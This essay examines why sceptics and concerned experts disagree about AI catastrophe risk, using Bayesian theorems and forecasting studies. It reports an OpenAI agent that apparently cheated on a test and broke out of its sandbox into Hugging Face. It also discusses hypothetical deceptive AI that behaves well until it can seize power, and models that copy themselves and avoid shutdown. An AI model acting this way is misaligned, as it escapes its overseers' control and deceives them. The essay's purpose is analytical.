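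Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’* quotes John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University. He sees OpenAI's announcement as part of a campaign, begun in 2019 with its GPT-2 model, to advertise how powerful its technology is by warning how dangerous it is. This reading assumes that OpenAI would have told much the same story if the danger were small. If so, the dramatic tone of its statement is almost no evidence of danger. But Hugging Face had reported the break-in five days earlier, so publicity can't explain the break-in itself. Thickstun responds that AI is getting better at finding security flaws, which helps defenders as well as attackers. That is reassuring only if defenders get the technology in time and use it.

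In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, denies that the agent went rogue. He says it did what it was asked and found a way to cheat. His description is reassuring only if one assumes that the danger comes from machines that form their own goals. The main argument for high risk doesn't assume this, because power is also useful for achieving goals that people have given a system. A concerned reader can therefore accept Woodward's description and still be alarmed.

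Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University blamed OpenAI for being "maybe a little sloppy" with its tests, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox*, though he also saw potential for security incidents. If sloppiness is the whole explanation, more careful companies can prevent a repeat, but this assumes that care will still be enough when agents are more capable. Researchers quoted in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (Sabin, 2026) reject that assumption and say that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents. They in turn assume that agents will get better at escaping faster than people get better at containing them.

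The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the claims made for language models, partly agrees with both views. In *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, he takes some comfort that the system was cheating on a test and had not set its own goals, and he notes that the missing safeguards might have stopped it. But he calls the episode a wake-up call because he expects safeguards to fail at times and more such incidents to follow.

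Readers' assumptions about whether the test set-up was careless can greatly affect how far the same evidence moves them. In an invented example, two readers both give a 20% chance to the claim that people will lose control of much more capable agents. They agree that if the set-up was careless, a break-in like this had a 30% chance of happening whether or not the claim is true. If the set-up was careful, they put the chance at 30% if the claim is true and 5% if it is false. After the break-in, a reader who was already 90% sure that the set-up was careless raises the probability of the claim only to 21%, while a reader who had given carelessness a 10% chance raises it to 50%.

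These two move in the same direction, but the incident could also lower someone's estimate. Jern and colleagues discuss a 1991 experiment in which supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same account of a safely contained breakdown. Each group became surer of its original view about whether nuclear power was safe. The supporters may have expected occasional breakdowns at any plant and cared mainly about containment, while the opponents may have thought that a safe plant wouldn't break down. Hugging Face's security staff and their own AI agents detected the July break-in. Someone who judges a system by whether people catch its failures could count that as a success, but not someone who judges it by whether it fails at all.

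### Disagreements too deep for argument

The philosopher Robert Fogelin argued in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985) that reasoning cannot resolve some disputes. He thought argument works only between people who already share many beliefs and preferences, including views about what would settle the question, and he called disputes that lack this common ground deep disagreements. One of his examples was abortion. Two careful, consistent and unprejudiced people can agree on every biological fact about a fetus and still disagree about its moral status. Each can offer considerations that the other has no cause to accept as reasons.

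Andrew Lugg replied in 1986 that common ground often results from discussion and need not exist beforehand. People who begin with little in common can investigate together, try out each other's suggestions and find points that neither had thought of. Dana Phillips argued in 2008 that the parties need not share any beliefs about the subject, as long as they share the habits of good argument, such as listening to objections and answering them. Richard Feldman proposed in 2005 that a dispute can also end rationally when both people see that they should suspend judgement.

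Feldman's proposal doesn't fit the AI dispute well. Someone who suspends judgement between a risk of 0.1% and a risk of 30% still has to decide how much precaution to support, and she has not returned to the sceptic's position. Lugg's reply fits better, because the two observers of the safety tests could discover that they disagreed about detection and look for evidence on that, even though discussing the spotless record couldn't settle their dispute.

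Most of the AI dispute doesn't seem deep in Fogelin's sense. Truong and colleagues found that LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what the technology can do now, but disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. These questions are very hard, but both men could say what sort of evidence would bear on them. Disagreement about which reference class to use is closer to Fogelin's sense of deep, because each side's view of which similarities matter comes from its general picture of what AI is.

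His thesis applies best to people who reject the question itself. Bareis and colleagues doubt that anyone can assess such distant futures as more than plausible or implausible, so they don't offer a lower estimate than Carlsmith's. They want attention to shift from the worst possible consequences to the companies, infrastructure and politics on which any future with AI depends. Changing Carlsmith's numbers would not answer them. But two of his six premises concern the incentives to build powerful systems and the damage those systems do once people use them, and Bareis and colleagues could discuss both without accepting that multiplying all six gives a meaningful probability.

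Truong and colleagues warn that disagreements about AI that now rest on forecasts and causes could harden into conflicts of identity and values. If that happened, listeners would take a researcher's claim that a model can tell when it is being tested as a sign of which side she was on, and they might stop asking whether she was right.

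## Whether more shared evidence brings agreement

People who still care whether a researcher is right may hope that the two sides will agree once there is enough evidence. Two theorems seem to support this hope, one for people who start with different opinions and see the same evidence, and one for people who start with the same opinions and see different evidence.

### Two theorems about agreement

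David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that opinions merge under certain conditions. Suppose two people watch the same sequence of events for ever, and neither gives a probability of zero to anything the other thinks possible. Each can then be certain that their forecasts of everything still to come will grow as close as anyone could ask. In symbols, let P and Q be the two people's probabilities and x₁, …, xₙ the first n observations. The largest gap between their forecasts, over all future events A, is

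dₙ = max |P(A | x₁, …, xₙ) − Q(A | x₁, …, xₙ)|

If P and Q give zero probability to exactly the same events, both people are certain that dₙ will shrink towards 0 as n grows.

The theorem puts no limit on how long agreement can take. QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions* simulates two people watching a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. One begins by expecting about 11% heads and the other about 89%. (Strictly, a related theorem covers a coin with one fixed bias.) After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differ by only about one percentage point. But dₙ is still 0.23, because their probabilities that heads will make up more than about 64% of tosses in the long run differ by 23 percentage points. By the lecture's approximation, dₙ would take nearly 14,000 tosses to fall below 0.05.

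The other theorem comes from Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*. Two people share a prior and then learn different things. If their new credences in a claim are common knowledge, those credences must be equal. Common knowledge means that each person knows both figures, knows that the other knows them, knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. Writing I₁ and I₂ for what each has learned:

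if it is common knowledge that P(A | I₁) = q₁ and P(A | I₂) = q₂, then q₁ = q₂

To prove this, let M be everything that is common knowledge between them. The different things the first person might have learned divide M into separate cases. Her credence in A is q₁ in every case, since otherwise q₁ would not be common knowledge. The probability of A given M is therefore also q₁. The things the second person might have learned divide M differently, but the same reasoning gives q₂. There is only one probability of A given M, so q₁ and q₂ are equal.

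Two people can each know the other's credence and still disagree. Aumann gives an example that works with a four-sided die. Ann learns whether the roll was low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and Bob learns only whether it was a 4. They each consider the claim that the roll was a 1 or a 4, and it was in fact a 1. Ann's credence is 1/2, Bob's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's. But Bob can't tell whether Ann knows his credence, because he thinks the roll may have been a 3, in which case she would not know whether it was 1/3 or 1.

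They can reach agreement by telling each other their probabilities. When Bob says "1/3", he tells Ann nothing new, because she already knew that the roll wasn't a 4. But if the roll had been a 3, his answer would have shown her that the claim was false. So when she says "still 1/2", Bob can rule out a 3, and he moves to 1/2 as well.

*The Complexity of Agreement*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, proves that two people with a common prior need only on the order of 1/(δε²) messages to bring their estimates within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, however much each of them knows. For a gap of 10 percentage points and a 90% chance of success, that is about a thousand messages, up to a constant factor. Aaronson had suspected that people go on disagreeing because reaching agreement would take too long in a real conversation, and his proof showed that this suspicion was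 wrong.

Aaronson also shows how strange such a conversation would be. Bob says useful quantum computers have a 5% chance of arriving by 2050, and Alice replies that the chance is 90%. If they share a prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average. A concerned researcher who tells a sceptic her estimate of AI risk doesn't expect the sceptic's next estimate to be anywhere near hers.

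| Condition | Theorem | In the AI dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Neither person rules out anything the other thinks possible | Blackwell and Dubins | Mostly holds, since few people on either side claim certainty |
| Both see the same evidence | Blackwell and Dubins | Holds for published results, but not for companies' internal tests or an engineer's thirty years of experience |
| The evidence goes on without end | Blackwell and Dubins | Fails, because people must decide within years and a catastrophe could end the sequence |
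| Both start from the same prior | Aumann | Fails, because different reference classes give starting points as far apart as 0.1% and 67% |
| Their credences are common knowledge | Aumann | Mostly fails, because people who publish a figure can't be sure that others believe they mean it |

The failure of the common prior is the most serious problem for Aumann's theorem. The economist John Harsanyi argued that rational people could differ only because they had different information. Aaronson applies this idea by tracing differences of opinion back through careers, friends and kindergarten teachers to genes. He asks how confident you should be in an opinion if different genes would have led you to the opposite one. This is a good reason for modesty on both sides, but if a sceptic puts the risk at 0.1% and a concerned person puts it at 30%, it doesn't settle which figure they should adopt. Aumann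 noted another possible explanation for disagreement, that people who respect each other's intelligence may still suspect each other of systematic bias.

People who share a prior may still disagree after seeing the same evidence if it is a bare statement from a source whose workings nobody understands. *Inertial Updating with General Information* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2026) studies people who trust such a statement and change their beliefs as little as possible to fit it. Suppose two people both give 10% to a takeover by machines, 20% to a disaster through misuse and 70% to neither. They then read in a report they trust that a takeover is at least twice as likely as a misuse disaster. One of them might keep the total risk at 30% and split it into 20% for takeover and 10% for misuse. The other might measure the size of the change differently and end with about 17% and 8.5%, a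 total of about 25%. Under the paper's theory, both have updated in a Bayesian way.

### Hypotheses that predict the same observations

Blackwell and Dubins' theorem is about forecasts, and people who agree on every forecast can still disagree about what explains the observations. Statisticians call this a problem of identification. If hypotheses H₁ and H₂ predict the same observations up to some decisive moment, then at every earlier point

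P(x₁, …, xₙ | H₁) / P(x₁, …, xₙ | H₂) = 1

A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds between the two hypotheses unchanged, whether n is ten or ten million.

The claim that a dangerous AI system would behave well until it could prevail creates this problem. Suppose a concerned person assigns a 70% probability to a new system being safe, 20% to its being dangerous and careless enough to show it, and 10% to its being dangerous but patient enough to wait until it can prevail. A sceptic assigns 98.9%, 1% and 0.1%. The system then behaves perfectly for long enough that both rule out the careless kind. The concerned person's estimate that it is dangerous falls from 30% to 12.5%, and the sceptic's falls from 1.1% to about 0.1%. Further good behaviour would not change either person's estimate unless the system had become able to prevail and still behaved well.

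Sceptics complain that this makes the claim untestable. Andreessen makes the same objection to the arguments for existential risk, and it is strongest here. If someone says that a colleague with a perfect thirty-year record is waiting for a chance to rob the firm, another year of good conduct can't refute the accusation, and most of us would think worse of the accuser than of the colleague.

The sceptics are right that good behaviour isn't evidence that a system is patient, but it isn't evidence that the system is safe rather than patient either. The sceptic's remaining 0.1% comes from her prior, just as the concerned person's 12.5% does. We trust the colleague because we know a lot about people, including how rarely they wait thirty years to steal, and we have no such knowledge of advanced AI.

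Outward behaviour alone can't show whether an AI system is hiding its aims, but researchers can also examine the inside of its neural network while it is behaving well. Similarly, a bank can't tell from a clerk's work at the counter whether he is waiting for a chance to embezzle, but it can look into his debts. Researchers can also study weaker systems. If hiding aims takes skill, some less skilful predecessors should have tried it and failed. But these methods test the claim only if the people worried about catastrophic risk say beforehand which findings would lower their estimate of it.

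The two hypotheses must also give each test result exactly the same probability for the likelihood ratio to stay at 1. If a patient system had a 1% chance of being detected in each independent test, and a safe system never triggered a false alarm, 300 clean tests would have a likelihood ratio of about 1/20 for "patient" over "safe". With a 0.01% chance per test, the ratio would be 0.97 and the tests would provide almost no evidence. How much we learn from good behaviour therefore depends on how well a patient system could hide, as in the example of the spotless record.

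### Slight doubt about what the evidence means

*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that people who are almost sure how to read the evidence do not always end up close to agreement.

In the standard model, both people know how often each kind of result occurs under each hypothesis. For example, 70% of safety tests might give alarming results if the risk is high and 10% if it is low. They can then learn which hypothesis is true from a long enough series of tests. Acemoglu and colleagues let people be slightly unsure of these percentages. Suppose that 40% of the results are alarming after many thousands of tests. That rate is surprising under either hypothesis, so both people have to judge which one fits it better. If one thinks a 40% rate is twice as likely when the risk is high, and the other thinks it is twice as likely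 when the risk is low, their probabilities of high risk move from 50% each to 67% and 33%. More tests won't settle the disagreement, because both people already expect about 40% of future results to be alarming.

Reducing the doubt does not necessarily bring agreement. For every standard model, Acemoglu and colleagues construct an arbitrarily small doubt that leaves both people nearly certain they will disagree substantially in the long run. Each is almost sure that she will find the truth, but not that the other person will. The result depends on how the doubt is distributed. In the example they analyse most fully, agreement is fragile if the probability of surprising rates falls off slowly, as in a Pareto distribution, but not if it falls off as quickly as in a normal distribution. Nobody knows which distribution is the better description for AI safety tests.

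More evidence of the same kind can undermine the conclusion it first supported. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine inspectors who find radioactive residue at three sites and conclude that the country has a secret weapons programme. If they then found residue in every building, they would suspect their instruments. Similarly, a test that found deception in a few advanced models might be alarming, but if it found deception in every model, including ones too simple to deceive anybody, people would stop trusting the test.

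In their model, people's beliefs may also grow close, stay close for a long time, and then diverge again. The first results carry only coarse information, which people with slight doubts interpret in nearly the same way, but their beliefs can separate once finer details begin to matter. If sceptics and people concerned about AI risk moved closer over a few years, that would be welcome, but it would not prove that they were going to agree.

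### Learning that two questions go together

In most known examples of rational polarization, people disagree about a background factor, such as whether a model can detect tests, and move apart on a single question. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2026) shows that the same evidence can move people apart on every question at once.

His example has two questions with two possible answers each, and it translates easily to AI. The questions could be whether advanced systems will have lasting goals of their own, and whether their capabilities will grow gradually or jump suddenly. A sceptic leans towards the reassuring answer to both, and a concerned person leans towards the alarming one. Then both learn that the answers go together, perhaps because research shows that systems with lasting goals would rapidly improve themselves and that systems without them would not. The MTAIR team's map includes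 a connection of this kind. The discovery rules out the two cases that mix a reassuring answer with an alarming one, but it doesn't favour either of the remaining two.

| | Sceptic before | Sceptic after | Concerned before | Concerned after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lasting goals, gradual growth | 3/8 | 3/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| No lasting goals, sudden jump | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Lasting goals, gradual growth | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
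| Lasting goals, sudden jump | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/4 |
| **Total for no lasting goals** | 5/8 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| **Total for gradual growth** | 5/8 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 1/4 |

The sceptic's probability of a reassuring answer to each question rises from 5/8 to 3/4, and the concerned person's falls from 3/8 to 1/4. The discovery rules out the mixed cases, which had held half of each person's probability and kept their views moderate. The sceptic thought two reassuring answers three times as likely as two alarming ones, so when only those cases remain, her probabilities must be 3/4 and 1/4. Danenberg proves that, with two yes-or-no questions, this is essentially the only kind of public evidence that can permanently polarize people on both. Learning that a reassuring answer to one question comes with an alarming answer to the other could not do so.

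Both people still change their estimates of the risk in the same direction. If a catastrophe required both lasting goals and a sudden jump, the sceptic's estimate would rise from 1/8 to 1/4 and the concerned person's from 3/8 to 3/4. If either were enough, their estimates would fall from 5/8 to 1/4 and from 7/8 to 3/4, respectively. A survey that asked about lasting goals and a sudden jump separately would show polarization but not this shared change.

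Danenberg proves that some such common ground must remain. Some claims become more likely as the answers become more alarming, such as "both answers are alarming" and "at least one is". No piece of public evidence can make the sceptic less confident and the concerned person more confident in every claim of this kind. One piece of evidence can do this for a narrower set of claims, those saying that a particular answer is alarming or that several are alarming together. But polarization on this narrower set can't survive an unlimited supply of the same kind of evidence.

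These results concern what can happen. Danenberg also gives an example in which polarization is likely, but the more likely polarization is, the smaller it has to be.

### Factions without bad faith

*Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) summarises models the philosopher David Freeborn built in 2023 and 2024 with larger sets of connected beliefs. Each simulated person has a Bayesian network that includes background beliefs, such as a general worldview or a view of which sources are reliable. The simulated people agree on how the beliefs are connected and on the nature and reliability of the shared evidence, and differ only in their priors. They can still split into factions whose members agree with one another on many questions. As they share evidence, their beliefs as a whole become more alike, even while their answers to the question they care about move apart.

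In *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, Weatherall and O'Connor (2018) extend their earlier model of distrustful researchers to several unrelated questions, with trust now depending on agreement across all of them. The simulated researchers split into camps whose members share opinions across these questions, and their distrust generally makes their beliefs less accurate.

Checking whether people's views on unrelated questions also line up could help show what divides them over AI. Views about whether AI systems will have lasting goals and whether their abilities will jump suddenly may go together because the questions are connected, as in Freeborn's models. But if a person's estimate of AI risk also predicted her opinion on an unrelated technical question, distrust would be a more likely explanation. Sharing more results would then do little until people trusted one another's work.

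Freeborn and colleagues also studied 3,051 discussions from an online forum where people post an opinion and publicly acknowledge replies that change it. Replies that conceded a point were more likely to change the poster's mind, while replies that relied on logic and evidence were slightly less likely to. Writers may turn to statistics when they face someone stubborn, so this doesn't show that evidence itself makes a reply less persuasive.

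In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, the philosophers Michael Nielsen (not the Nielsen who worries about doomsday cults) and Rush Stewart criticise the general belief that rational people who learn the same evidence will resolve their disagreements. They call this the optimistic thesis about learning, and show that it is false even for perfect Bayesians. One of their examples can be put as a bet that pays if a fair coin lands heads and AI is dangerous, or if it lands tails and AI is safe. A sceptic who gives danger a 10% chance and a concerned person who gives it 90% both think the bet has a 50% chance of paying. Once they see the coin land heads, the sceptic puts that chance at 10% and the concerned person puts it at 90%, and tails would have separated them just as far.

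Nielsen and Stewart also weaken Blackwell and Dubins' condition that neither person rules out what the other allows. A person who meets the weaker condition must be certain that the two of them will eventually either agree or polarize, but she can no longer be certain that they will agree. In some cases she has to give polarization a real chance.

This shows that shared evidence doesn't guarantee agreement, but it doesn't show that evidence usually divides people. The parties to the bet disagreed about AI from the start, and the coin only exposed their disagreement. When people interpret a result in the same way, as two doctors do with a high temperature, their views move in the same direction, and often closer together. I think a failure to converge is therefore weak evidence of bad faith, which matters because attempts to bring the two sides together have produced little convergence.

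### Evidence that comes too late

Evidence that would eventually settle the question may come too late. If a dangerous system exists and waits for its chance, its attempt to take power may be the first evidence that distinguishes it from a safe one. Blackwell and Dubins' theorem allows two people to disagree until that attempt and agree completely only afterwards.

The parties also disagree about how much time there is to gather evidence. Sceptics who expect gradual change expect small failures before any large one, so they see little risk in waiting. People who expect a sudden jump think those warnings may never come. A proposal to wait for more evidence is therefore not neutral between them.

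The strength of each year's evidence matters too. If a concerned person starts at 30% and every year brings mildly reassuring evidence with a likelihood ratio of 0.9, she will need about 36 years to get down to 1%. If the risk is in fact high and each year's evidence has a ratio of 1.1, a sceptic who starts at 0.1% will need about 64 years to reach 30%. With yearly ratios of 0.5 and 2, the concerned person would need less than six years and the sceptic about nine. Another year of good behaviour in ordinary use may have a ratio close to 1, so agreeing in time depends mostly on tests for which the two sides predict clearly different results.

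## What happened when the two sides worked together

In 2022 and 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran two projects that brought together people from both sides of the dispute over AI risk. In the first, participants tried to persuade one another. In the second, they also looked for tests on which the two sides would predict different results.

### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Some were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events such as elections and wars, usually no more than two years ahead. The rest were experts, including AI researchers at leading laboratories, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who study existential risk. They discussed AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and the organisers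 rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

The AI experts and superforecasters in the tournament did not persuade each other much. The median expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, according to Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. For a catastrophe, which the tournament defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Experts also gave higher figures than superforecasters for extinction from nuclear weapons and from disease, but the difference was much larger for AI.

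In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published scores for the 38 near-term questions whose answers were known by the middle of that year. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more so. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the examples of three standard tests, covering mathematics problems, exam questions from many subjects, and questions about long texts, on which language models scored significantly higher than participants had expected. Superforecasters had predicted that an AI would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts had predicted 2030. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced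 gold-medal scores in July 2025.

A concerned reader may take this as a reason to distrust the 0.38%, because the group that was less worried about AI also understood its progress less well. The strength of that reason depends on why superforecasters chose such a low figure. The scores count against them if they expected AI to improve too slowly to be dangerous this century, but are hardly relevant if they expected very capable AI and doubted that it would kill everyone. The second reason seems to have mattered more to the sceptics in the institute's next project, most of whom were superforecasters from the tournament. Their median probability that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 was 90%, slightly above the concerned group's 88%.

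The experts' more accurate forecasts of AI progress don't confirm their 3% estimate of extinction risk either. None of the near-term questions could test whether capable AI would lead to extinction, and the two groups had often agreed about the near term while disagreeing about extinction.

### Eight weeks of collaboration

Some readers of the tournament's results thought that the superforecasters had never fully understood the case for AI risk. The blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that they had considered it alongside a dozen other questions, with only a couple of months for discussion. Others complained that too few of the experts knew much about machine learning.

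Rosenberg and colleagues designed the second project partly to test these complaints. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. It ran through April and May 2023 with 11 people on each side. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament, all of whom had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1%. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well, whom the organisers expected to give figures above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had recommended several of them.

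The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined more narrowly than usual. Humanity would have to die out, or a collapse beginning before 2100 would have to keep either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. If machines took permanent control but left billions of people alive and reasonably prosperous, that would not count.

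The sceptics prepared by reading a series of essays on why this century may be the most important in history, and other material that Open Philanthropy staff suggested. Most of them also attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their estimates considerably. Between calls they argued on an online forum, where moderators stepped in when the tone became combative.

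| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics before | Sceptics after | Concerned before | Concerned after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The two groups' median estimates moved slightly closer, but the sceptics' mean fell, so on that measure they became less worried. Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. Six of the concerned participants lowered theirs and none raised them.

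Few of these changes came from the other side's arguments. Shortly after GPT-4 came out, three of the six concerned participants who became less worried said governments and the public were taking AI more seriously than they had expected. One of the three went from 60% to 30%, partly because leading figures in the field had signed a public statement about the danger. Another participant went from 65% to 55% after deciding that machines might take over without killing everyone. Under the broader definition, which includes a permanent loss of control, that person may have been as worried as before.

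The study had no comparison group of similar people who followed the news for eight weeks without talking to their opponents. Such a group might have changed its views just as much.

### Whether they understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The two sides might misunderstand each other's arguments, expect different events by 2030, expect different events in the longer run, or disagree about matters beyond AI.

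To test the first explanation, the researchers asked everyone at the end of the project for the three best arguments on each side, then compared each group's summary of its own case with its opponents' summary of it. The summaries matched well. Both groups said sceptics argue that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing every human is hard, and that the arguments for AI risk are mostly theoretical. Both also said concerned people point to rapid progress, the difficulty of giving AI the right goals, and companies' incentives to hurry. However, sceptics often credited the other side with the argument that a possible disaster this large deserves great care even if it is unlikely. The concerned participants seldom used that argument, perhaps because they didn't think the disaster was unlikely.

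In their report's summary, Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against misunderstanding as the cause, but in the conclusion they call it strong evidence. "Moderate" seems closer, because a student can summarise a proof correctly without seeing why it works, and some participants complained that the other side still misunderstood them. Still, the result counts against the idea that explaining the argument once more would change sceptics' minds.

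### How to score a crux

To test the second explanation, the participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising ones into 33 questions that took participants about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour each. All but one would have an answer by 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely an event was, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if that event happened.

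The organisers then calculated what each person's estimate would be if the event did not happen. They could do this with the averaging rule that the suspicious observer of the safety tests satisfied:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(not C) × P(U | not C)

where U is the existential catastrophe and C is the event in the crux. In their example, a concerned participant starts at 25% and thinks the event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, her estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it will rise to 29.7%. The average is 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7%, which is 25%.

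Counting cases shows why the average has to equal her starting point. Imagine 10,000 futures that match her beliefs. The event happens in 2,000 of them, and 124 of those (6.2%) end in catastrophe. It doesn't happen in the other 8,000, and 2,376 of those (29.7%) end in catastrophe. The total is 2,500 out of 10,000, or 25%, which is her starting point. Learning whether the event happened tells her which group she is in, but it can't change the total across both groups.

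One sceptic discovered this rule during the project. They had put the risk at one in a hundred million, but then realised there was a 50% chance they would revise that figure within seven years, almost certainly upwards, so they multiplied it by ten.

A crux is useful to someone if she expects its answer to improve her forecast. Rosenberg and colleagues call this its value of information. They measure it with a scoring rule that gives a forecaster the logarithm of the probability she assigned to what actually happened. On this rule, someone who holds a credence of q when the right figure is p can expect to gain

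D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

by switching to p. The value of information is the average gain over the two possible answers:

P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

With logarithms to base 10, the concerned participant gains about 0.054 if the event happens and 0.0025 if it doesn't. The probability-weighted average is about 0.013. Learning from an oracle whether AI would cause a catastrophe would be worth 0.244 to her, so the crux is worth about 5% as much. Most of its value comes from the possibility that the event happens, because that would surprise her.

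The logarithm gives more weight to changes between small probabilities. Going from 0.1% to 0.2% doubles the estimated danger, and Rosenberg and colleagues regard that as often more significant than going from 15% to 18%. Even so, a sceptic at 0.1% has little room to raise her estimate. She can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to ever reaching 1%, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% accounts for her whole 0.1%.

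### Why the best shared crux closes so little of the gap

A question can be informative for both people without bringing them closer together. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore also calculated its value of discrimination, which is the amount by which they would expect two people's disagreement to shrink once the answer was known. If the people's credences are a and b, their measure of disagreement works out as

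(a − b) × log(odds of a ÷ odds of b)

A question's value of discrimination is how much two people disagree now minus how much they would disagree, on average, after learning the answer. It is negative if the answer is expected to increase their disagreement.

Across all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, the best shared crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off outside a controlled environment. METR is an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. This question was the most unifying for 49 of the pairs, while the next best was the most unifying for only seven.

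The median pair on this question were a concerned participant and a sceptic whom the researchers call Yael and Blake.

| | Yael | Blake | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 22.9% | 0.20% | 22.7 points |
| If METR finds these abilities | 30.5% | 0.22% | 30.3 points |
| If it does not | 19.4% | 0.196% | 19.2 points |

Yael gave the finding a 31.5% chance and Blake gave it 15%. Rosenberg and colleagues combined these into a single probability of about 22%. At that probability, the disagreement should shrink by 5.35% on the logarithmic measure. They also give the new gap as 21.48 percentage points, but they got that figure by applying the logarithmic 5.35% to the original gap of 22.7 points. Averaging the two gaps in the table gives about 21.7 points, so the pair should expect to end up about one point closer.

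The gain is small because each person's estimate, averaged over the possible findings, has to stay where it started. If Yael and Blake had agreed on how likely the finding was, the expected gap would have been 22.7 points, however dramatic the finding. The expected gap shrinks only because they disagree about what METR will find. It stays at 22.7 points using Yael's 31.5% probability for the finding and falls to about 20.9 using Blake's 15%.

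A crux therefore works best when two people disagree about whether something will happen but agree about what it would mean. In an invented example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would go to 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and below 1% if it didn't, but Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Learning whether it happened would remove nearly all their disagreement. The project's closest case was a pair who gave METR's finding chances of 55% and 1%, and resolving that question would remove about 23% of their disagreement. Blake would barely react to the finding, so most of his dispute with Yael is about what such abilities would mean.

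Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that different expectations for 2030 don't explain most of the disagreement. They did not ask how people would react to several surprises at once, which might change their views much more than any single surprise would. Better questions might also exist, and the researchers invited readers to suggest some.

### What would change each side's mind

The figures below are medians, so a row may combine answers from different people.

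| Event by 2030 | Chance (concerned) | Chance (sceptics) | Concerned estimate if it happens | Sceptics' estimate if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the three abilities | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| At least three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned side agree that a solution to alignment exists in principle | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
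| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| American economic growth averages 4% or more | 25% | 10% | 25% | 0.1% |

The sceptics wanted to see demonstrations. Their median estimate would rise tenfold if METR reported the three abilities, and about as much if an AI secretly swung a democratic election. A theoretical solution to alignment would greatly reassure the concerned participants but make no difference to the median sceptic. Further research on one side's main uncertainty would therefore often not change the other side's estimate.

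Many popular topics turned out to be poor cruxes. Neither faster economic growth nor a law requiring companies to test AI before release would change the median estimate on either side. More surprisingly, four peer-reviewed demonstrations that AI models pursue resources or self-preservation as a means to other goals would not change it either. Some participants thought such results would be too easy to produce, and one sceptic had already reviewed a paper that claimed to have found this behaviour.

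Of the questions that would be answered by 2030, the most informative for each side was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would pay attention to superforecasters, and the concerned participants to safety researchers. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants saw a change of mind as a sign of important new evidence than that they were deferring to their friends. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about safety researchers said a change in those researchers' views would not affect their own estimates.

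That question would be expected to widen the gap. A concerned participant at 30% would fall to 15% if the safety researchers became less worried, and would rise to nearly 34% if they didn't. The sceptic in the median pair would not react either way, but thinks the researchers almost certainly won't change their minds, so combining the two people's probabilities gives more weight to the outcome in which the concerned participant becomes more worried. With METR's question, the outcome sceptics expect would instead reassure the concerned side.

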